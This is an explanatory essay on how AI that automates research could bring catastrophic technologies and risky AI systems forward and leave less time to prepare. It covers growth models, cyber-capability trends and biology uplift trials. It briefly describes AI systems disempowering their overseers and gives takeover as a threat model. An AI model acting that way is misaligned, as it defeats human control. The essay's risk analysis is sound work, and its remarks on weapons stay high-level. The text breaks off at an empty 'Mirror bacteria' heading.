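# How AI that speeds up research could bring dangers forward, and what that does to the time for safety work and policy

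## The argument and its premises

Automated research is research that AI systems do and people used to do, and it has already begun inside the companies that build AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the developer Anthropic that put the share of its approved code written by AI systems at low single digits in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less.

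If AI systems speed up research in biology, chemistry or materials science, discoveries will come sooner than they would from human researchers alone. These would include harmful discoveries as well as cures for diseases. A weapon that is decades away at today's pace could arrive within years, and so could an AI system that nobody can control. The treaties, factories and trained staff that might protect people could still take as long to prepare as they do now.

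As premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. Some technologies that could do enormous harm are possible, and nobody has invented them yet.
2. How soon somebody invents them depends largely on how much research effort people and machines put in.
3. AI could multiply that effort many times over.
4. Much of the preparation for such technologies runs at the speed of people and institutions, and AI would not speed it up to the same degree.
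5. So the time to prepare shrinks, and for some dangers it may become shorter than the preparation takes.

Few people doubt that dangerous inventions are still to come. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima, so a list of future weapons drawn up in 1930 would have left out the worst of them. A list made today would include engineered pathogens and atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by steering reactive molecules into place. 80,000 Hours also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated a 1 in 30 chance that human-made risks nobody has foreseen will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120 (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects). This is one person's judgement, but if the discoveries of the century to 2120 came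 in ten years, most of whatever risk they carry would fall in those ten years.

The link between research effort and the date of an invention is looser. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the supply of skilled researchers has historically driven and limited technological progress. They use a growth model from economics to argue that AI will more likely than not add enough research effort to bring a century of progress in a decade. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, which advance by reasoning and simulation, and smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, which have to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

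Most of the disagreement is about preparation, because the conclusion does not follow if AI speeds up protective work as much as dangerous work. Chan and colleagues think that whether it does depends on the field. In computer security, attack and defence both happen largely inside computers and might keep pace with each other, although organisations could still be slow to install the defences. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas somebody has to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and give it to each person. On this view, the premise about preparation holds for only some dangers and has to be checked for each one.

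*Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page written mainly by Katja Grace, makes a closely related argument. It argues that people can already foresee some technologies as threatening as nuclear weapons, that there are probably others, that AI will likely hasten all of them, and that risks are more threatening if humanity faces them sooner. The summary gives no support for the last step, which a sceptic would challenge first. If preparation moves at human speed, however, a plague in 2035 would be worse than the same plague in 2075 because people would have had forty fewer years to get ready. Grace and her co-authors list the counterargument that more cognitive labour should also hasten the work of reducing such risks, so the dispute is again about how fast preparation would go.

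Three more arguments on the same page concern who holds the technology more than when it arrives. Small groups might gain great destructive power without anyone else gaining a defence. Projects to cause mass destruction have until now needed many workers, most of whom would refuse, and AI labour would remove that obstacle. A larger number of powerful technologies would also create more chances for a catastrophic accident. Grace and her co-authors concede that the size of these effects is unclear. The arguments do bear on timing in one way, since a state laboratory might have a capability years before a terrorist group could, and AI help could shorten that gap too.

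### AI itself, and what AI helps to invent

Two kinds of danger could come early. The first is from AI systems themselves, which might disempower the people in charge of them if the systems' goals conflict with human interests and they can outsmart those people. The second is from technology that AI helps to invent, such as a pathogen or a swarm of armed drones, which would be dangerous no matter who invented it. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the two separately. They compare the second with the Industrial Revolution, which caused many problems, most of them not about steam engines or spinning jennies.

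Making AI obedient would not by itself stop people from using it to develop weapons. An obedient research system would follow its owner's instruction to design a pathogen unless its developer had trained it to refuse.

The timing also differs. When the danger is AI itself, the systems that do the research and the dangerous systems are the same, or are one generation apart. A new weapon takes longer because the AI has to become good at the relevant science, somebody has to apply it to the problem, and experiments and construction have to follow. During that time, people could use the same AI systems for protection, provided they can trust them.

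Some cases fit neither description well. A small group could use AI to seize a country without the AI rebelling, and perhaps without any new invention beyond AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come before the risk of AI itself taking over, because a takeover is easier when AI is helping people who already hold some power.

### Dates and windows

Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2026 a weapon is thirty years away at today's pace of research. Its *baseline date* is then 2056. Its *arrival date* is when someone can first use it. This depends on the *speed-up factor*, the number of years of progress at today's pace that happen in one calendar year. If the factor is 10 from 2026 on, thirty years of progress take three years, and the weapon arrives in 2029.

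The *lead time* of a protective measure is the time from the decision to the working result, say eight years for a treaty with inspectors and laboratories. The *preparation window* is the time from the start of preparation to the danger's arrival. The measure can be ready in time only if the window is at least as long as the lead time. At today's pace of research, governments could start on the treaty as late as 2048. If AI makes research 10 times faster, the window is only three of the eight years they need, even if they start at once.

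The acceleration need not begin today, of course. If a danger is *N* years away at today's pace and research speeds up by a factor *s* after *d* years, the danger arrives in

*d* + (*N* − *d*) / *s* years.

If a tenfold speed-up starts in 2030, the same weapon takes 4 + 26/10, or 6.6 years, and arrives in the second half of 2032. A government that starts preparing in 2026 has more than six years, while one that waits until the speed-up is under way has about two and a half. Preparation that takes five years would be finished in time only in the first case, and the eight-year treaty would come too late in both.

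This assumes lead times stay the same. If AI also cut the treaty's lead time tenfold, it would fall from eight years to less than ten months, and even a three-year window would be ample.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speed-up by imagining the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 packed into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, starts in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.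 Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked his submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do it.

His brother Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

An obvious objection is that if everything ran ten times faster, Kennedy would think ten times faster too and reach the same decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, writing that history would have taken the same course if every process had accelerated equally. So they offer a second version, in which technology advances as it really did between 1925 and 2025 but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People therefore have a tenth of the thinking time for each new development, just as they would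 if technology advanced ten times faster and they thought at their usual speed.

The second version is the better guide to the argument, though it leaves out help from AI. In a decade of automated research, AI advisers could do much of the reading and analysis. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that this might help a good deal, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to keep limiting how fast anyone can make good decisions. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this rule may partly explain why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Congress could shorten that notice period, but it is unclear how many other delays could be reduced as easily.

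Neither version is evidence that such an acceleration will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that fast progress brings difficulties of its own, mainly because human decisions would struggle to keep up, and that people should prepare for them now. They state outright that they are not arguing that fast progress is worse than slow progress. They do expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. The total risk could still stay the same, since ten times the yearly risk over a tenth of the years adds up to roughly the same amount. Whether the total rises depends on how much of the risk builds up with time and how much comes from going through the transition at any speed.

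### Where the idea comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good had set out much of the argument by the end of the 1950s. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. The argument therefore covered research in general, not only AI research, from early on. In a better-known statement, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

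In these passages, Good worried about control. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge put more weight on dates. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would likely happen within the next century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then turned to the order of events, and argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) for trying to get protective technologies before the dangerous ones.

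In a 2016 passage quoted by AI Impacts, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that one of the main ways AI could transform the world was by accelerating the development of enormously powerful technologies. He thought the potential damage in the wrong hands was "nearly limitless". In his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*, he introduced the term PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He argued that AI that could do this alone might be enough to bring about a radically unfamiliar future this century.

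By September 2026, people who run AI research were making this argument. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academic computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They write that an intelligence explosion could "dramatically bring forward the risks" of advanced AI and of the technologies it enables. They add that some safeguards, whether laws, institutions or physical defences, take years to build, so a government that waited for the capabilities to appear before starting would finish too late. Their evidence is mostly about AI research, however, and they are less sure that faster progress in AI would lead to faster progress in biology or weapons. They concede that even AI that is superhuman across the board may not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials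 need supply chains, and developers have to comply with regulation.

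## How automated research could speed up technological progress

A speed-up would probably begin in AI research itself. The work is almost entirely digital and often has clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Chan and colleagues add that when an AI system finds a way to improve AI software, its developer can use the improved system on the next problem almost at once, whereas putting a better chip to use takes years because it depends on factories and data centres. They therefore ask what would happen if only the software improved and the number of chips stayed roughly the same.

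Even with a fixed number of chips, AI could do the work of millions of researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and a model uses about half a million tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction. The estimate applies once AI systems match human experts at research and cost about as much to run as they do now.

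### A research process that feeds itself

To model the feedback, Chan and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

*dA*/*dt* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *dA*/*dt* is the rate at which it improves, and *E* is research effort, counted in effective researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If it is below 1, they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, and the gain is smaller. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find once the easy ones have gone. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate:

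growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β

If β is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the percentage by which the same staff can improve it each year. Something similar has happened in agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, where maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

As long as people do the research, *E* depends on budgets and on how many people train as researchers. Under full automation it depends on *A*. Suppose a developer halves the computing power it takes to run an AI system of a given ability. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* doubles along with *A*. The developer might instead use better software to train a more capable system on the same chips. In that case each AI researcher is worth more, and Chan and colleagues assume that effective effort again rises in proportion, although they call this assumption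 "potentially questionable". Either way, *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ − β), where *c* = *k*^λ.

Each doubling of software quality now enlarges the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up easy ideas, which divides it by 2^β. The ratio of these exponents, *r* = λ/β, is called the *returns to research effort* and determines whether progress speeds up. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and if it is exactly 1, doublings come at a steady pace. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

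For their worked example, Chan and colleagues take estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The difference λ − β is 0.39, which means that each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency from software improvements alone. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, the software has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is

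4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then the speed-up factor for AI software has passed 10, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The table compares this example with two invented cases that start from the same 4.5 months. In the last column, λ is 0.7 and β is 1.

| Months taken by | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
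| 3rd doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| 7th doubling | 0.9 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| 9th doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine | 17 | 41 | 107 |

If *r* is 0.7, nine doublings make the AI workforce 512 times its original size, but they take nine years in total, and the ninth alone takes almost two.

Even with a low *r*, replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers could make progress much faster for a while, even if it then slowed down. The worked example leaves out this initial jump because it starts at today's pace.

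### How well anyone knows *r*

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. Their 90% credible intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability, are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes a process that fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds that software improvement would feed on itself and accelerate.

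The intervals also leave out some possible errors. The estimates come from years when companies were buying chips very quickly, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers may have come from the chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. With a fixed number of chips, *r* could therefore be lower than the historical figures. But *r* could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and because one exceptionally able AI researcher might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not.

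The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually take λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The growth in chips may explain part of the difference. The ratio *r* is easier to measure than either exponent, λ or β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both grow steadily. If *r* stays at 1.39 but λ is only 1, then β must be 0.72, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

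The starting pace is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast AI algorithms become more efficient, which range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year, depending on the author, the scale of training and which parts of development they count. At 2.5-fold a year, one estimate for the largest training runs, the first doubling takes 9.1 months, and the 17 months in the example become 35. At tenfold a year, they become 14. The starting pace could therefore move the date by a year or two, but whether *r* is above or below 1 matters far more.

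### Chips, unfinished automation and slow rounds

The equation includes only researchers and ideas, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models. A much larger AI workforce would have to share the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI researchers might learn to do this better. Attempts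 to measure how far extra labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose that AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest as slowly as now. Research is then ten times faster, and adding more AI researchers cannot speed it up further. With 99% of the work automated, the limit would be a hundredfold. The last few per cent therefore matter a great deal, and nobody has good data on which tasks they will be. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research.

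Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce "growth spurts". If training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes only one of them a hundred times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls by just under half. Progress looks explosive at first, then stalls until AI can improve the other step too. Some steps can also only improve so far. If a piece of low-level code already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, researchers can at most double that performance.

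In the worked example, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take only about 19 months in total. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely good at that point. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this outcome, although hardly anyone believes that it would happen. Most writers, including Chan and colleagues, also apply the term to an enormous but finite acceleration.

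Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the infinity to the assumption that software improves continuously, when in reality it improves in rounds. He compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. A round of AI research, whose length Ord calls the *generation time*, can take months. If the generation time has any lower limit above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, so software cannot become infinitely good in that year no matter how much each round adds.

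Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. They take two years to double the speed of computers, then one year because they now think twice as fast, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit and growth would never reach infinity.

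Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could cut the time each round of AI improvement takes to nearly zero. Some rounds take seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the instructions and tools it works with, but these account for a small part of AI progress and would soon stop yielding improvements. He finds it more plausible that progress would first accelerate as AI systems take over from people and the rounds get shorter. It would then settle at a steady, much faster pace once the rounds could not shrink further, and finally level off as the software approached some ceiling.

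His argument gives a reason to doubt the later part of the worked example. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. At that pace, software quality would have to rise 64-fold between the start of one run and the start of the next. Developers might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making that training much shorter, but nobody knows the limits of either method.

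Ord points out that even without feedback or an explosion of any kind, AI that made research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress each year. That steady speed-up would be enough to seriously shorten the time to prepare.

### From AI to technology in general

Turning better AI software into new technologies, such as pathogens or materials, takes further research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years, or roughly double every year, to produce a century of progress at today's pace in that time. The increase has to be much more than tenfold because ideas get harder to find (β) and researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's work (λ).

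A rough calculation gives a number of similar size. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or fifty-fold over a century, and progress at today's pace already depends on that growth. Fitting a century of that progress into a decade multiplies the effort needed by about ten again, to about 500 times today's level. Any duplicated work pushes the number higher.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast AI research effort could grow once AI systems can collectively do as much of the thinking in research as all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, limits on electricity have stopped training runs from growing by then, and there is no self-improvement loop. The computing power available for running AI systems doubles each year and algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (In one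 passage they write ten billion, but fivefold growth for ten years gives ten million.) By their model, this would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion therefore doesn't require AI improvement to feed on itself. That would make progress faster still, but ordinary growth in chips and efficiency is enough. The chips alone are almost enough, since doubling every year for ten years makes a thousandfold increase, which is above 600 even if the software never improves. An *r* below 1 would therefore weaken this argument less than it would weaken the one about an intelligence explosion. The argument depends much more on AI matching human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades.

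The argument also depends on a shortage of thinking being what holds research back. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could do the same work, and remote researchers cannot do hands-on laboratory work. Laboratories, pilot plants and patients for clinical trials would not multiply along with the AI systems. To allow for this, they round the required growth in research effort up from 600-fold to about 1,000-fold, then multiply it by ten to get 10,000-fold. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, still well below the fivefold growth in their conservative scenario.

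The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and for some research no factor would be large enough. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on trials in patients. If AI cut the other four years to nothing, the drug would still take six years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. More thinking would speed this up further only if it also made the trials shorter.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, in part, that the average rate of progress does not depend on the slowest fields. If mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough, the world could make a century of progress in a decade with none in medicine or high-energy physics. This is true of the average, but how soon a danger arrives depends on the rate of progress in the field it comes from. A century of progress in mathematics in ten years might do little to hasten a weapon that requires long laboratory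 work.

Their other replies apply more directly to laboratory science. With so much AI labour available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most informative experiments, running them in parallel and analysing the results. AI systems could also reuse old data, or run simulations in place of some experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures, which might have taken millions of researcher-years to determine by experiment. This is strong evidence, but it covers only one problem, for which AlphaFold could learn from decades of laboratory measurements. Many fields have no comparable data, and someone would have to collect it first.

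### The case for a slower pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful applications and adopting them, and argue that people and organisations limit the speed of the last two stages. Factory owners waited decades for the main benefits of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories and the way their staff worked. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine or on the roads, organisations have another reason to go slowly.

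Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI could overcome these limits by reasoning alone. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI developers have to learn it by deploying systems, and cost and safety restrict how quickly they can do that. Experiments on people or whole societies are slow for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks as a guide to practical usefulness, since a system that passes a professional exam may still be unable to do the job.

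This argument is persuasive as a forecast about the economy but less so about danger, because a danger arrives when someone can *first* use a dangerous capability. A weapon needs only one group that can build it, not millions of customers or a redesigned factory system. The point about experiments still applies to that group, and so does the point about unwritten knowledge if the weapon depends on laboratory skill.

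Adoption inside AI companies has been quick, as the rise in AI-written code at Anthropic shows. A defender of the essay could fairly answer that programming is an unusually easy case, because a computer can check much of the work within seconds and mistakes usually take little effort to correct.

Cunningham and colleagues' model separates the "narrow" capabilities that help AI systems improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore become dramatically better at improving its own algorithms, and at mathematics and programming, while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace because the necessary data were missing. AI research would then speed up without a matching increase in the pace of biology or engineering. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that an AI system can test a change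 to its own code and see the result immediately, but advances in biology may have to wait for slow and noisy results from the real world.

### How strong the loop is now

The number *r* applies to a future in which AI does all the research on AI. For the present, when people and AI systems share the work, Cunningham and colleagues multiply *r* by two more numbers. One is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. The other is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its algorithms become 1% more efficient. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of all three is above 1. In the model of full automation, effort grows in proportion to software quality, so the two extra numbers multiply to 1 and the total is simply *r*. Today the product of those two numbers is probably smaller. With *r* at 1.39, it would have to be at least 0.72 for acceleration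 to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues quantify this feedback loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since the first coding agents came out. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the figure has been rising and such an acceleration could come in the near future. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Errors in the data could easily be as large as the gap between 9% and 15%, in either direction.

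Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. These figures call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of work AI completes also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest exactly as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if people spend much of their time checking what AI has done.

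The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete in about half of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Over two years, the slower rate makes tasks about 11 times longer, and the faster rate makes them 256 times longer. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse used the slower rate to suggest that AI could automate many month-long tasks within three to six years. Chan and colleagues use the faster rate to project that AI could complete tasks of several months by mid-2028.

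This trend is becoming harder to follow. METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and METR does not consider its current tests a guide to longer tasks. Ord adds that even an infinite score would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. An AI system with that score could still lack the creativity, or the ability to learn from a few examples, that research requires. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

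In the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing more of what they know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how research spending is divided between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on how this spending is divided.

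## How much earlier each danger would arrive

How much earlier a danger arrives depends on how far away it is at today's pace and how much of the remaining work AI can speed up. For illustration, if a tenfold speed-up (*s* = 10) starts in three years (*d* = 3), a danger 40 years away at today's pace (*N* = 40) arrives after *d* + (*N* − *d*)/*s* = 3 + 37/10 = 6.7 years. The table repeats the calculation for three other distances, and its last column assumes that AI cannot speed up 30% of the work.

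| Years away at today's pace | Years to arrival if all work goes ten times faster | Years to arrival if 30% of the work stays at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 80 | 10.7 | 31.5 |

The most distant dangers move forward the most. In the middle column, the danger ten years away arrives 6.3 years early, and the one 80 years away arrives more than 69 years early. People could reasonably have left that later danger to their grandchildren, but it is now less than 11 years away, about as close as the nearest one had seemed.

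The speed-up also brings the dangers closer together in time. At today's pace, the last of these four would arrive 70 years after the first, which might be long enough to deal with them one at a time. After the speed-up, all four would arrive within seven years, and the same ministries and laboratories would have to prepare for them at once.

The last column assumes that 30% of the work, such as animal trials or building a pilot plant, goes no faster than now. A year of progress at today's pace then takes 0.3 + 0.7/10, or 0.37, years, so the overall speed-up falls from 10 to 2.7. The danger 40 years away arrives after 16.7 years, a decade later than in the middle column. Even if better AI did the other 70% of the work instantly, the danger would still take 14.1 years to arrive.

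Rearranging the formula as *N*/*s* + *d*(1 − 1/*s*) shows how much an error in each input changes the predicted arrival date. With a tenfold speed-up, misjudging *N* by ten years shifts the date by only one year, while misjudging the start of the speed-up, *d*, by ten years shifts it by nine. With a speed-up of 2.7, the same errors shift it by 3.7 and 6.3 years.

Real dangers differ both in their distance and in their share of slow work.

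### Cyber attack

Attacks on computer systems are the easiest danger to measure, because the AI system can carry out the attack itself and testers can try it on practice targets. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), measures progress much as METR does, by the length of the tasks that the best models can complete, but it uses cyber tasks and requires success in 80% of attempts. In November 2025, the institute's researchers estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, they had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) came out. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the revised trend implied. The researchers could not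 yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Such revisions can greatly change a projected arrival date. Suppose a type of attack requires a model that can handle tasks 32 times as long as the best current model can. That is five doublings, which take 40 months at the first rate and just under 24 at the second. Three months of new results would have brought the projected date forward by just over 16 months.

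The firm Lyptus Research used a similar method with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Both teams found an acceleration, but neither result shows that AI caused it by speeding up research. Reasoning models or increased spending on computing power might explain it.

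These measurements are close to their limit. Only six tasks in the AI Security Institute's set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute caps each model at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones. Without that cap, the success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon.

In a more realistic test, the institute had models attack two simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on the first in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed the attack on the second in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with some access to them, so the researchers drew no conclusion about defended systems.

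OpenAI's own risk ratings are a cruder measure, but they do cover defended systems. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber risk as a precaution, according to the model's system card. This was the first time it had treated a newly launched model that way. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the top level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The two ratings came about seven months apart. A company's rating of its own product is weak evidence of exact timing, but OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliged it to restrict access.

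Some serious AI-enabled cyber attacks are probably already possible, at least for the few people with unrestricted access to the best models.

### Engineered pathogens

The baseline date for biological weapons depends on the weapon and who is making it. Some are old technology for a government with money and specialists, since states including the Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa worked on them in secret in the twentieth century. AI could bring forward the date when people without training can make a known pathogen, and the date when anyone can design a pathogen much worse than those found in nature.

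The best evidence on untrained people comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. One group could use the internet and language models, and the other could use the internet without them. About four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the whole series, against about five (6.6%) in the other. With so few completions, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction, though probably not a large one. The group with language models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could be due to chance.

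This trial is much stronger evidence than anything before it, because earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. Its main limit is that the models date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

A small improvement in the models could also matter more than these figures suggest. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 56% chance of completing each one. About 5.5% of novices would finish the project, which is close to the trial's result. If better advice raised the chance at each step to 80%, about 33% would finish. Real steps differ in difficulty, and some depend on manual skill that written advice may not improve, so the true effect could be much smaller.

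The UK government gives a more worrying account of the AI Security Institute's findings, reporting that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares models with people who hold PhDs or have equivalent experience. The experts score 38% on the institute's biology questions, and leading models score far higher. These findings do not contradict the trial, because a model can outscore experts on biology questions and help a novice with one procedure without getting most novices through a long series of procedures.

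It is harder to estimate when someone could design pathogens worse than natural ones. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies found that AI models for biology have only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. As long as this is true, a designer would have to test each candidate in a laboratory, where AI saves the least time. Better prediction would remove some of that testing, so the share of slow work in the formula could shrink as AI improves.

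### Mirror bacteria

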